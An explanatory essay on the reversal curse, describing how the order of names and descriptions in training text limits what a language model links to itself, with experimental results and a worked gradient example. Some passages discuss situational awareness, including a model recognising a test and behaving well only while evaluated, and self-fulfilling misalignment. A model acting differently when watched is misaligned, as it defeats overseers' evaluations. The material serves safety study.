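# How the order of names and descriptions in training text limits what a language model connects to itself

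## Names, descriptions and the self: what has to be connected

A large language model that has learned a fact in one word order often cannot produce it in the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A when given B. In the paper's main example, a model that has learned the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be able to say who Tereshkova was but not who the first woman in space was.

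For a cosmonaut's biography, this is a gap in general knowledge. It has other consequences when the text describes AI systems, because the model in training may be one of them. Training text includes news about chatbots, papers on how laboratories test them, and a good deal of fiction about machines that turn on their makers. Researchers worry that a model could pick up bad behaviour from such descriptions, or use them to work out what it is and when someone is testing it. In both cases the model has to connect three things that the text keeps separate: its own output, a name and a description. Some of those connections may exist in only one direction.

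### Where a model's facts come from

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its probability for a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps called gradient updates. Each update makes the tokens that came next in the text a little more probable given the tokens before them. Pretraining does this over a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads, and produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay for the AI developer Anthropic, that predicting text well takes considerable ability. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs the algorithm for multiplication. To continue a story about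 a man asked to give an ex-colleague a reference for a job he wants himself, it needs some model of the man's motives. The model learns facts in the same way. When the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" appears in the text, training makes its later words more probable after its earlier ones.

A base model continues text of any kind. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer formats text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and adjusts the parameters until the assistant's turns are helpful and harmless. As an example of the amounts of data involved, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better material (a stage known as midtraining), and finally on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.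 Post-training is one kind of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text. Researchers also fine-tune models on invented facts, which cannot have been in the models' earlier training data, to see what the models can then do with those facts.

Once the assistant is in service, its parameters normally stay fixed and only the prompt changes. Developers usually put a system prompt before the conversation, containing instructions and often a statement of identity such as "You are an AI assistant". An identity cue is anything in the prompt that indicates which system the model is, such as a name, a maker or a role.

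A model can get a fact it needs for an answer in two ways. In-context information is in the prompt, while out-of-context information was learned in training and must be recalled. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If a model immediately replies "Camilo José Cela", Evans presumes that it has combined two recalled facts (Swift's birth in 1989 and Cela's prize in 1989) without writing either down. This is a two-hop task; a one-hop task needs only one recalled fact. If the model writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989" before it answers, that fact is now in the context and the rest of the task is easier.

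It is less certain when the model joins the facts. Evans gives two possibilities in *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, the slides for a 2023 talk. The model may retrieve one fact after the other when it is asked the question, or training may have already combined them into a direct connection. In the second case, a chain of two links may have become one, which matters for any argument that counts the links.

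### The self, a name, a description and a behaviour

A model's "self" here means only the speaker of the assistant's turn, the "I" in "I can help with that".

Marks and colleagues distinguish this speaker, a character in a dialogue, from the network that writes its lines. The distinction is useful because the word "I" carries no fixed set of facts. In pretraining text it referred to millions of different speakers, nearly all of them human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, showed the influence of that text when someone asked why humans crave sugar and it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". Either training or the prompt has to attach the right facts to the speaker.

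A name is a label such as "Pangolin". A description states what the bearer of the name is or does, for example that it answers in German or that a company named Latent AI makes it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented both the chatbot Pangolin and the company in *Taken out of context*, a companion to the paper on the reversal curse. The behaviour is the German reply itself. Description and behaviour are distinct, since a model can reproduce the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" and still carry on in English. Replying in German takes a separate step, from a stated fact to a way of acting.

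### Why the links have a direction

Take "Pangolin answers in German" as a piece of training text. It is name-first text, since the name comes before the description. Training on it raises the probability of "answers" after "Pangolin", of "in" after "Pangolin answers", and of "German" after "Pangolin answers in". The name itself gets an update too, but only as a continuation of whatever stood before it in the document. A model that has to name the chatbot from its habit needs something else:

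P("Pangolin" | "The assistant that answers in German is")

The training loss for a name-first sentence has no term for the probability of the name given the description. Description-first text, such as "The assistant that answers in German is Pangolin", does train that probability. So name-first text teaches the model to produce the description when given the name (a name-to-description link), and description-first text teaches it to produce the name when given the description (a description-to-name link).

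A language model can assign a very high probability to "A is B" and a very low one to "B is A" without any incoherence, because its distribution is over strings of text and these are different strings. Bayes' theorem relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A within one joint distribution, but it does not require the model to give both sentences a high probability.

A model trained on "A is B" could sensibly raise the probability of "B is A" too, because people vary their word order and a text that contains one version makes the other more likely to appear somewhere. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund and colleagues) tentatively suggests that models do not generalise this way because the gradient update is "myopic": it depends on predicting B from A, regardless of any future need to predict A from B. The paper does not rule out that a model could store the pair symmetrically, but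 in its tests the right name was no more probable after its description than a random name. The failure affects only recall, since a model can easily reverse "A is B" when the statement is in its prompt.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the reversal curse for any relation and its inverse, not only for statements of identity. The definition therefore covers pairs such as "Latent AI makes Pangolin" and "Pangolin comes from Latent AI". "Directional limit" is the wider term for any case in which a model can use a learned fact in one direction but not the other.

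A description of an AI system can fit many systems, unlike the descriptions usually used in tests. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the usual test material as invented celebrities, each with a description that fits nobody else. For example, Daphne Barrington directed one particular film, and Uriah Hawthorne composed one particular piece. Many chatbots answer in German, so a model that hesitates to name Pangolin on that evidence alone may be right to hesitate. A generic description, such as "AI systems resist being switched off", names no system, so there is no name to recover in either direction.

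### The amnesiac and the newspaper

Even a model that had learned every link between names and descriptions would still need to know which of them refer to itself. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with a story. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia so severe that he does not know who he is. He reads about the actor Brad Pitt in a newspaper, and now knows various facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that the actor must take medicine every day for a serious illness, he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be that actor.

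He lacks self-locating knowledge, which is knowledge of which person or thing in the world one is. The idea comes from philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses several such cases. In the best known, the philosopher John Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that the sack is in his own cart. Before that moment he already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. If he had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could even have believed that John Perry was making a mess and gone on pushing his cart. Neither the description nor the name leads him to straighten the sack until he thinks "I am making a mess".

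For a language model, the corresponding step is self-identification, in which the model treats a named or described system as itself. This need not involve inner experience. *Taken out of context* gives a formal version based only on outputs. A model "knows" a proposition if it answers yes to every wording of the question of whether that proposition is true. It meets the self-locating condition if, whenever it knows that a certain output would earn it the most reward, it produces that output. A model that can explain how systems of its kind pass a test, but doesn't use the explanation when it takes the test, is in the position of the man with the newspaper. The paper makes no great claims for the formalisation, which also mixes knowledge with motive, so a model that knew exactly what it was but had no tendency to seek reward would fail the condition.

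The analogy is imperfect because a developer can tell a model who it is by putting "You are Pangolin" at the top of every conversation, whereas Brad Pitt has to discover who he is.

### Two chains

Suppose the system prompt contains those three words and the user asks about the weather. To reply as the training text says Pangolin replies, the model has to follow this chain:

self → name → description → behaviour

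The prompt supplies the first link. For the second, the model must recall the description from the name, a connection it learns from text that puts the name first. For the third, it must turn the description into a German sentence about the weather. If the prompt says only that the speaker is Latent's assistant, the model must first recall the name from the maker, which makes the task two-hop. Word order matters for this step too. "Latent released Pangolin" puts the maker and the name in the order the model needs to recall them, and "Pangolin comes from Latent" reverses that order.

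Now take away the identity cue. The model has only its circumstances to go on: the replies it has already given, the sort of question it is getting, the format of the prompt. To recognise itself or its situation it has to follow a different chain:

behaviour or circumstances → name → further facts

Here the model first needs a description-to-name link. Name-to-description links can supply the rest, such as who made the system and how they test it, only after the model has the name. The name can also be that of a test. Berglund and colleagues imagine a prompt with its examples labeled as coming from "Smith et al."; a model could use that label to recall the paper and how the test works. Most tests carry no such label, so the model would have to recall the paper that describes the questions from what they look like.

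The first chain is relevant to self-fulfilling misalignment, where a model learns to behave harmfully because its training text describes AI systems behaving that way. Tice and colleagues, who credit the term to Turner (2025), propose that this happens through out-of-context learning, in which the model absorbs statements about AI during pretraining and acts on them later, when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. The second chain is relevant to situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used, and its ability to act on that knowledge. A model with harmful aims could use this knowledge to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

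If most text about AI systems were name-first, directional limits would probably obstruct recognition far more than imitation, because name-first text supplies the link from name to description that imitation needs. Generic descriptions might make imitation easier still, since a model that a prompt addresses as an AI assistant can connect itself with statements about AI assistants without a proper name. The limits don't always prevent recognition, though. Text about a well-known system may come in both orders, and a model given the name in its prompt doesn't have to work back from the description to the name.

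## Why a fact learned in one order is missing in the other

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model learns any link from a description to a name when its training text puts the name first. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a family of base models from 2020, on short sentences about celebrities invented by GPT-4, then asked about these people in both directions.

They divided the facts at random into three subsets of 30. The name always came first in one subset, and the description always came first in another. Facts in the last subset appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. Every fact had 30 paraphrases for each order in which it appeared, making 3,600 documents. A paraphrase could be much wordier than the original sentence, but it always kept the name and description in the same order.

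The test used questions and sentence openings from outside the training data. Berglund and colleagues took the model's most probable answer and accepted only an exact match. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

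The 50.0% is partly an effect of the scoring, since it is easier to match a name word for word than a description.

Counting only exact matches could miss a weak link. If training had raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would still answer with something else. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the probability of the right name after its description with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. They tested the name-first facts on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs for each size. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven the random name was slightly more probable. The runs share the same 30 facts, so they are not twelve independent tests, but they show no sign of a weak link that a larger sample would reveal.

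The failure also persisted across the learning rates and batch sizes tested, and in Llama, a model family from another developer. When trained on 100 facts per subset with 100 paraphrases of each, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order but 0.0% in reverse. An experiment with instructions instead of biographies showed the same pattern.

### The same gap after pretraining

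Fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences does not closely resemble how a model normally learns facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) instead trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography started with the person's name and had one sentence for each of six facts: birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. One biography describes Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton.

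For half of the people, Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the model on questions that gave the attributes and asked for the name, together with the answers. Although training included many such questions, the model's accuracy on the other half was close to zero, even when the question listed all the attributes and asked only for a first name. Accuracy remained close to zero with 50 times as many people and models 5.5 times as large.

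In one variant of the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li put the full name at the front of every sentence, shuffled the sentences and wrote five versions for each person. From the second sentence on, the name came after descriptions of the person, but the models still failed to recall the name from the attributes. This is probably because they could copy the name from earlier in the text and never had to recall it during training. Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name so that some attributes came before its first appearance. If this carries over to text about AI systems, an article that introduces Pangolin in its opening line and repeats the name throughout would do little to teach a model to recall the name from a description.

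Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found the asymmetry with a different method in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how much an additional training sequence would change the probability the model gives to a particular answer. They scored the influence of various training sentences on the answer "Zorald Pfaff" to the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with both the person and the country invented. Reworded sentences kept a high influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the description did not lower it further. The reversed sentence apparently made the string "Zorald Pfaff" a little more probable without connecting it to the presidency.

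Translation showed the same effect. In one example from a model with 52 billion parameters, a training text of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Putting the Mandarin first cut this to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes around the model's final parameters, and Grosse and colleagues accept that a model might still learn to generalise across word orders through a nonlinear process that the method misses. Retraining avoids this weakness, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results with biographies also suggest that models don't generalise from one order to the other.

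### One gradient step, worked through

A very small model is enough to show where the asymmetry comes from. Let every token x have an input vector u_x, which the model uses when it reads the token, and an output vector v_x, which it uses when it predicts the token. A matrix W connects the two. The score of token y after token x is

s(y | x) = v_y · W u_x

and the probabilities come from the scores in the usual way, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum over all tokens:

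p(y | x) = exp s(y | x) / Σ_z exp s(z | x)

Now train on the two-token text "a b", where a stands for "Pangolin" and b for "German". The loss is −log p(b | a). One gradient step with learning rate η changes the matrix by

ΔW = η (v_b − v̄) u_aᵀ

where v̄ is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them after a. The step therefore pushes the prediction after a towards b and away from what the model would have predicted anyway. For any pair of tokens, the resulting change in score is

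Δs(y | x) = η · [v_y · (v_b − v̄)] · [u_a · u_x]

The first bracket measures how closely y resembles the next token in the text, compared with the average prediction. The second measures how closely x resembles the token that came before it.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, a, b, c and d. The input vectors are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others), and so are the output vectors. W starts at zero, so every token has a probability of 25%, and the learning rate is 1. For b after a, the first bracket is 1 − 0.25 and the second is 1, so the score rises by 0.75. The scores of the other three tokens after a fall by 0.25 each. The probability of b after a ("German" after "Pangolin") rises from 25% to about 48%.

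For a after b, the second bracket is u_a · u_b, which is zero, so the score does not change and the probability of "Pangolin" after "German" stays at 25%. More training on the same text would raise the probability of "German" after "Pangolin" towards 100% but still leave the reverse at 25%.

The uniform predictions and the learning rate affect only the size of the rise. The exact zero comes from the right angle between the two input vectors. Real models satisfy this condition only roughly, but a little overlap does not produce a reverse link. If u_a · u_b were 0.2, the score of a after b would fall by 0.05, and so would the scores of c and d. "Pangolin" would therefore gain no advantage over the wrong names, which agrees with the probability test on GPT-3. For the reverse score to rise, the output vector of "Pangolin" would also have to resemble that of "German" more than the average prediction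 does, and there is no obvious reason why the vector for a chatbot's name should resemble the vector for a language.

W can also score the two directions differently. Suppose instead that each token had a single vector for both reading and prediction, and that W had to be symmetric, so that the score of b after a always equalled the score of a after b. The same training step would then raise both scores by 0.375. Such a model would learn every association in both directions, even when the reverse made no sense. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) make this point about symmetric loss functions, which could lead a model trained on "John is tall" to learn "tall is John".

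The example also keeps the vectors fixed and trains only W. Real training changes the vectors as well, and this turns out to matter.

### What the theory proves

Zhu and colleagues analyse a model almost identical to this one, over the whole of training and with some examples of reversal in the data. All the pairs but one appear in both orders, as when a text gives both an author's book and the book's author. The remaining pair appears in one order only. The token vectors are random and have many dimensions, which makes them nearly orthonormal. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss on the missing order obeys

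L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where L is the training loss, t is the training time and ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss can fall to a thousandth of its initial value while the reverse loss is still at least 93% of its own. The other pairs do not help.

The same result holds for a transformer with a single layer (current language models have many). The training sentences have three tokens, a subject, a relation and an object, and the model's effective weights start at zero. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained order. In the other order it never exceeds 1/M, the chance of picking the right token at random from a vocabulary of M tokens.

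These are strong assumptions, and a real name usually takes several tokens. Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction on 24-layer transformers, though their main experiment still used one token per entity. The training data had 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. The networks learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but the probability of the right answer in the untrained order stayed flat or fell. The weights for that order remained close to zero, as the theory predicts.

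The same analysis applies to two-hop tasks. The theory implies that a one-layer model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate sentences does not learn to predict C directly from A, just as it does not learn the reverse of either fact.

### Whether transformers are bound to fail

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found a setting in which ordinary transformers do learn to reverse. They invented entities connected by six relations and their inverses. They trained the models on one group of entities in both directions and another group in only one, then tested them on the missing direction. Each entity was a single symbol with its own trainable vector, not a name spelled out in tokens. The models ranked the right answer at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of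 the right answer, so a perfect model scores 1.

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Standard transformers now got 0.0% of the reversals right, regardless of depth.

The vectors in the worked example were fixed, but a model that can adjust its vectors may be able to answer in the reverse order. It may store "Tom's wife is Mary" by placing the vectors for Tom and Mary so that a general husband-to-wife operation leads from his to hers. From enough other couples seen in both orders, it can learn that the wife-to-husband operation reverses the husband-to-wife one. It can then name Mary's husband without having trained on that order for this couple. This only works if the model represents Mary the same way when it reads her name as when it predicts it.

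Wang and Sun conjecture that real names cause trouble here because a transformer represents a name it has read in its lower layers and a name it is about to produce in its upper layers, and nothing forces the two representations to match. Grosse and colleagues had suggested much the same mechanism for their own results. In their account, if "Zorald Pfaff" comes first in the training sentence, the update changes the information about him in the lower layers but doesn't add it to the upper layers, which would have to produce his name. Wang and Sun call the mismatch between representations inconsistency, and treat it as a case of the "binding problem", an old question in cognitive science about how a brain or network joins scattered information about one thing into a single concept.

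A second proposed cause is entanglement. A model can reach its representation of an entity only through the tokens of the entity's name, so names that share tokens share some weights. An update about one entity then disturbs the model's representation of the other. If a developer released both a Pangolin Pro and a Pangolin Mini, training on one could distort what the model had stored about the other.

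To test these ideas, Wang and Sun built a model that recognises and predicts entities in the same internal space. It reversed many of the facts that the standard models had missed. It did worse with more layers, and in the deeper versions accuracy fell almost to zero once 20 entities shared each name token. These results support both conjectures, but the design relied on knowing in advance where in the network the entity representations would be, which nobody knows for a general-purpose language model.

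The transformers of Zhu and colleagues also had one token for each entity, but they failed to learn reversal. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Wang and Sun used between 2,500 and 100,000 entities to teach the inverse relations and trained for up to three million steps. It is therefore too strong to say that a transformer cannot learn reversal. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) also reject the idea of an inherent limit. Their pretrained model with a billion parameters reversed almost nothing after fine-tuning on one order alone, but its success rate reached 50% with a different mix of training data.

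Even a model that answers in both directions may store the fact twice, once for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that learn by filling in hidden words. The models could answer a reversed question only when training had made them predict the entity that was the answer. Their internal representations were consistent with two separate entries and showed little sign of a single one that worked in both directions.

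Research on masked diffusion models supports the view that the training objective is a large part of the cause. These models learn to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and they suffer much less from the reversal curse than models that predict the next token. If the first word of "Pangolin answers in German" is hidden, the model has to predict the name from the words after it. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't fully explain the improvement, because a reverse question puts the blank at the end. They prove that a simplified one-layer model uses the same stored association between two tokens whether the blank comes first or last. The tokens' positions affect how strongly one attends to the other, but not what the association contains.

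### Deployed models and the effect of scale

To see whether the effect also appears in practice, outside controlled tests with invented facts, Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. Because a parent may have several children, they asked ten times per parent and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him as her son.

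The second percentage, 33%, covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the comparison for those pairs is between 100% and 33%.

Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They did not know what was in GPT-4's training data and could only assume that few texts mention the parent before the celebrity. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to word order. To check this, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama base models, which had no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The scores also depend on the prompt's wording, and a slightly different prompt might have raised them.

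Allen-Zhu and Li found a wider gap with sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence, GPT-4 could produce the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. A novel's sentences have a fixed order, and people rarely quote them in reverse, so this test is closer to a case where the training text runs in only one direction.

These 2023 figures describe models that OpenAI has since replaced. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) provides newer figures, comparing answers given with and without written reasoning and counting only facts that the model has encoded. For GPT-5, reasoning added 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, and it generally helped most where recall without reasoning was weakest. GPT-5 had encoded the facts but had more trouble recalling them when asked in reverse. However, these figures show gains rather than levels of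 accuracy, and they do not separate the effect of word order from other differences between the two kinds of question.

Making models larger has not by itself closed the gap in any of the controlled tests. The largest GPT-3 model was no more accurate on reversed facts than one with 1/500 as many parameters. Larger networks also did no better on the synthetic biographies. Among Wang and Sun's redesigned models, wider ones handled reversal slightly better, but deeper ones handled it worse.

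Larger models usually train on more text, which is more likely to contain a given fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues expect this to hide the reversal curse for much useful information, but not for the many people and things that documents rarely mention. An obscure chatbot would be one of those rarely mentioned things.

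## Name-first and description-first text have different effects

On open questions, a model trained on either name-first or description-first text can't produce whichever part came first. The effects of the two orders are no longer symmetrical when the model can choose its answer from a list.

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, using both the name-first and the description-first text. The test covered every fact in both directions, as an open question and as a question with four options. The wrong options came from the same group of celebrities, so the model had seen all four in training. One of the models, LLaMA3-8B, scored as follows:

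| Order in the training text | What the question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The open-question scores measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the reply, so a wrong answer can earn a few points. Guessing on the four-option questions would give 25%.

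After name-first training, the model picked the right name for a description from four options 78.3% of the time, although it could hardly ever produce that name without options. After description-first training, it usually produced the right name without options but did little better than guessing when choosing it from four. The other five models scored between 64.8% and 75.4% on four-option questions after name-first training, and between 22.3% and 28.8% after description-first training. Two models with 70 billion parameters showed the same difference.

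The same models were close to guessing on description-first text, even though it puts names and descriptions together just as often as name-first text does. Appearing together in training therefore can't alone explain which name and description the models matched.

### Recall that starts from the name

Lin and colleagues propose that language models have a "thinking bias", meaning that they answer questions about people by starting from the names in the question and recalling facts about them. Suppose a model must choose which of four people, including Daphne Barrington, directed "A Journey Through Time". The model recalls a description for each name and compares it with the question. Name-first training has taught it links from names to descriptions, so it can answer a reversed question by recalling facts in the order it learned them.

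Now suppose the question is who composed "Abyssal Melodies", and the model learned about the composer, Uriah Hawthorne, from description-first text. It again starts from the four names, but it can't recall the right description for any of them. It has a link from the description to Hawthorne's name and would use it if the question were open, but the list of names apparently keeps it from doing so.

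If this account is right, a model can pass the four-option test without any description-to-name link. That affects how to interpret the newer results in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. They call a question "reverse" if its answer is the entity that came first in the source text. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When the models had options to choose from, nine did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both kinds.

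Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. However, the options in a reverse question are the kind of entity that came first in the source text. A model with only forward links could check each option in turn, as Lin and colleagues describe, so picking the right one does not show that a reverse link exists.

To look for direct evidence of the habit, Lin and colleagues told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, then counted how often that fact had a name as its subject. When the question gave a description and the options were names, this happened 70.5% to 97.4% of the time. For 149 real celebrities, chat models without the extra fine-tuning did the same 90.9% to 98.0% of the time, although they could identify all these people from their descriptions alone. In one case,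 a model that had learned about Hawthorne from description-first text wrote that "Abyssal Melodies" was the work of Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and then chose him.

Writing a fact down first helped somewhat. After description-first training, three of the four models now chose the right name 42% to 48% of the time, perhaps because they sometimes started from the description after all. They stayed near chance when choosing a description for a name. The counts are fairly weak evidence on their own, since English sentences about people usually have a name as their subject, however the writer arrived at the fact.

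A second measurement estimated how much the answer depends on each attention connection, through which a transformer passes information from one token to another. This estimate, called a saliency score, multiplies the connection's weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. In two LLaMA2 models, connections from names to the position of the answer scored higher than connections from descriptions throughout the middle and later layers.

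This is unsurprising when the options are names, because the answer has to depend on them. Questions with one name and four descriptions are more informative, and the name scored higher there too. But the scores are averages per token, which could favour a short name over a long description with only a few important words.

The length of the names does not explain the models' choices. Lin and colleagues repeated the test on two models, using names like "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third" that had about as many tokens as the descriptions. The models still chose correctly 51.7% to 61.0% of the time after name-first training and 23.0% to 28.2% after description-first training. The same difference appeared with the titles and plots of invented novels. Lin and colleagues did not test the names of AI systems.

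### Attempts to train the habit away

The four-option scores stayed near chance even when Lin and colleagues trained on the description-first text 20 times instead of 3.

To give the models practice, they also added a second group of invented people, again with the description first, along with four-option questions about them and the correct answers. In some runs the answers included the reasoning. The models got better at new questions about the second group but remained near chance on the original people. The models had apparently learned more about the second group without learning a method they could apply to anyone else.

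Changing the training objective can largely remove the reversal curse for name-first text but leave it in place for description-first text. In blank-infilling, the model predicts missing tokens from the words on both sides of a gap. After name-first training, this method raised LLaMA2-7B's score on open questions asking for a name from 0.3% to 92.1%. After description-first training, the same model still scored only 5.3% on open questions asking for a description, and about 25% when given four options, the level expected by chance.

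Lin and colleagues suspect that a small amount of fine-tuning, even with a different objective, cannot easily undo a tendency formed during pretraining. They suggest that rewriting the training documents so that names come first may be the most effective remedy.

### Rules with the condition first or last

Text about AI systems often describes what a system does under some condition, such as when a user asks for something dangerous. In these sentences, the order of the condition and the behaviour may matter, as well as the order of the name and the description.

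Berglund and colleagues used instructions to test the effect of this order. They wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One training set gave the instructions in the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other in the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also contained the question followed directly by its answer, which showed the models how to carry out the instructions. The test used the remaining 100 questions, which appeared in training only within the instructions.

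Llama-1 models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answered correctly more than 80% of the time when the instruction put the question first, but less than 7% of the time when it put the answer first. With the answer first, accuracy varied between 0% and 7% during training without settling. Berglund and colleagues attribute the few correct answers to chance, since a model can occasionally be right by picking an answer from its training data that fits the topic.

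Both instructions mean the same thing, and a person who had read either could follow it. But an instruction that begins "Answer with Charlotte's Web" trains a model to predict the question from the answer, while the test requires it to predict the answer from the question. The 1,000 worked examples did not fix this, although they repeatedly showed the models that the instructions were meant for them.

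The 1,000 worked examples did not make up for this, although they repeatedly showed the models that the instructions were meant for them.

A description of Pangolin can put the condition first, as in "When a user asks about the weather, Pangolin answers in German", or the behaviour first, as in "Pangolin answers in German when a user asks about the weather". When the chatbot is in service, the prompt contains the condition and the model has to supply the behaviour. The first sentence trains the model to predict the behaviour from the condition. The second trains it to predict the condition from the behaviour, so by analogy with the instructions, a model might read it many times and never act on it.

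The analogy is incomplete because the instructions contained no name. "Pangolin answers in German when a user asks about the weather" also trains a link from the name to everything that follows. If the prompt names Pangolin, the model might recall the whole rule and apply it correctly, or it might recall only "answers in German" and reply in German whatever the topic. Berglund and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which would happen.

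### One trait in six phrasings

The table below uses the habit of answering in German as an example and shows what a model could learn from each phrasing if it had no other text on the subject. "Tested" refers to experiments with invented people, books or instructions, so applying the results to an assistant is always an inference.

| Sentence in the training text | Link it trains | Question it leaves unanswerable | Tested or inferred |
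|---|---|---|---|
| Pangolin answers in German. | Name to description | Which assistant answers in German? (without options) | Both tested |
| The assistant that answers in German is Pangolin. | Description to name | What language does Pangolin answer in? (with or without options) | Both tested |
| I answer in German. | Speaker to description | What language does Pangolin answer in? | Both inferred |
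| AI assistants answer in German. | Category to description | Which assistant answers in German? | Both inferred |
| When a user asks about the weather, answer in German. | Condition to behaviour | When should the reply be in German? | Link tested, gap inferred |
| Answer in German when a user asks about the weather. | Behaviour to condition | What language should a reply about the weather be in? | Link inferred, gap tested |

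The effect of the first-person sentence depends on where it appears. In the assistant's turn of a training conversation, "I" refers to the speaker whose lines the model will later produce, so the sentence can connect the trait to that speaker without a name. The model might then report that it answers in German but be unable to describe what Pangolin does, unless other text or the prompt identifies the speaker as Pangolin. For the generic sentence, the prompt only has to address the model as an AI assistant.

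### How real text about AI systems is ordered

How much this order matters in practice depends on how often text about AI systems puts the name before the description. No published study appears to have counted this for news, research papers, fiction or system cards (the documents in which developers report on a model's abilities and risks), though several have measured something related.

To investigate why language models have a habit of starting from names, Lin and colleagues took 101,584 English Wikipedia sentences containing a person's name and had a language model identify their subjects. In 76.9% of the valid sentences, the subject was or included a person's name. Lin and colleagues believe this imbalance in pretraining text causes the habit, but they acknowledge that a proper test would require training a model from scratch or having full access to a model's pretraining data.

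The figure is also only a rough guide to word order. For example, "Known for her films, Daphne Barrington lives quietly" has a name as its subject but puts the description first. Articles about AI systems may follow the same conventions as articles about people, but this count doesn't show whether they do.

Studies of news about AI mostly examine how human the technology sounds. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used software to label roles, such as speaker and topic, in 49,120 news sentences that mention AI. These roles do not determine word order, since the chatbot is the speaker in both "the chatbot said" and "said the chatbot". Mackiewicz and Aune at Iowa State University also examined word choice and found that news writing does not typically describe AI in human terms, according to News From The States.

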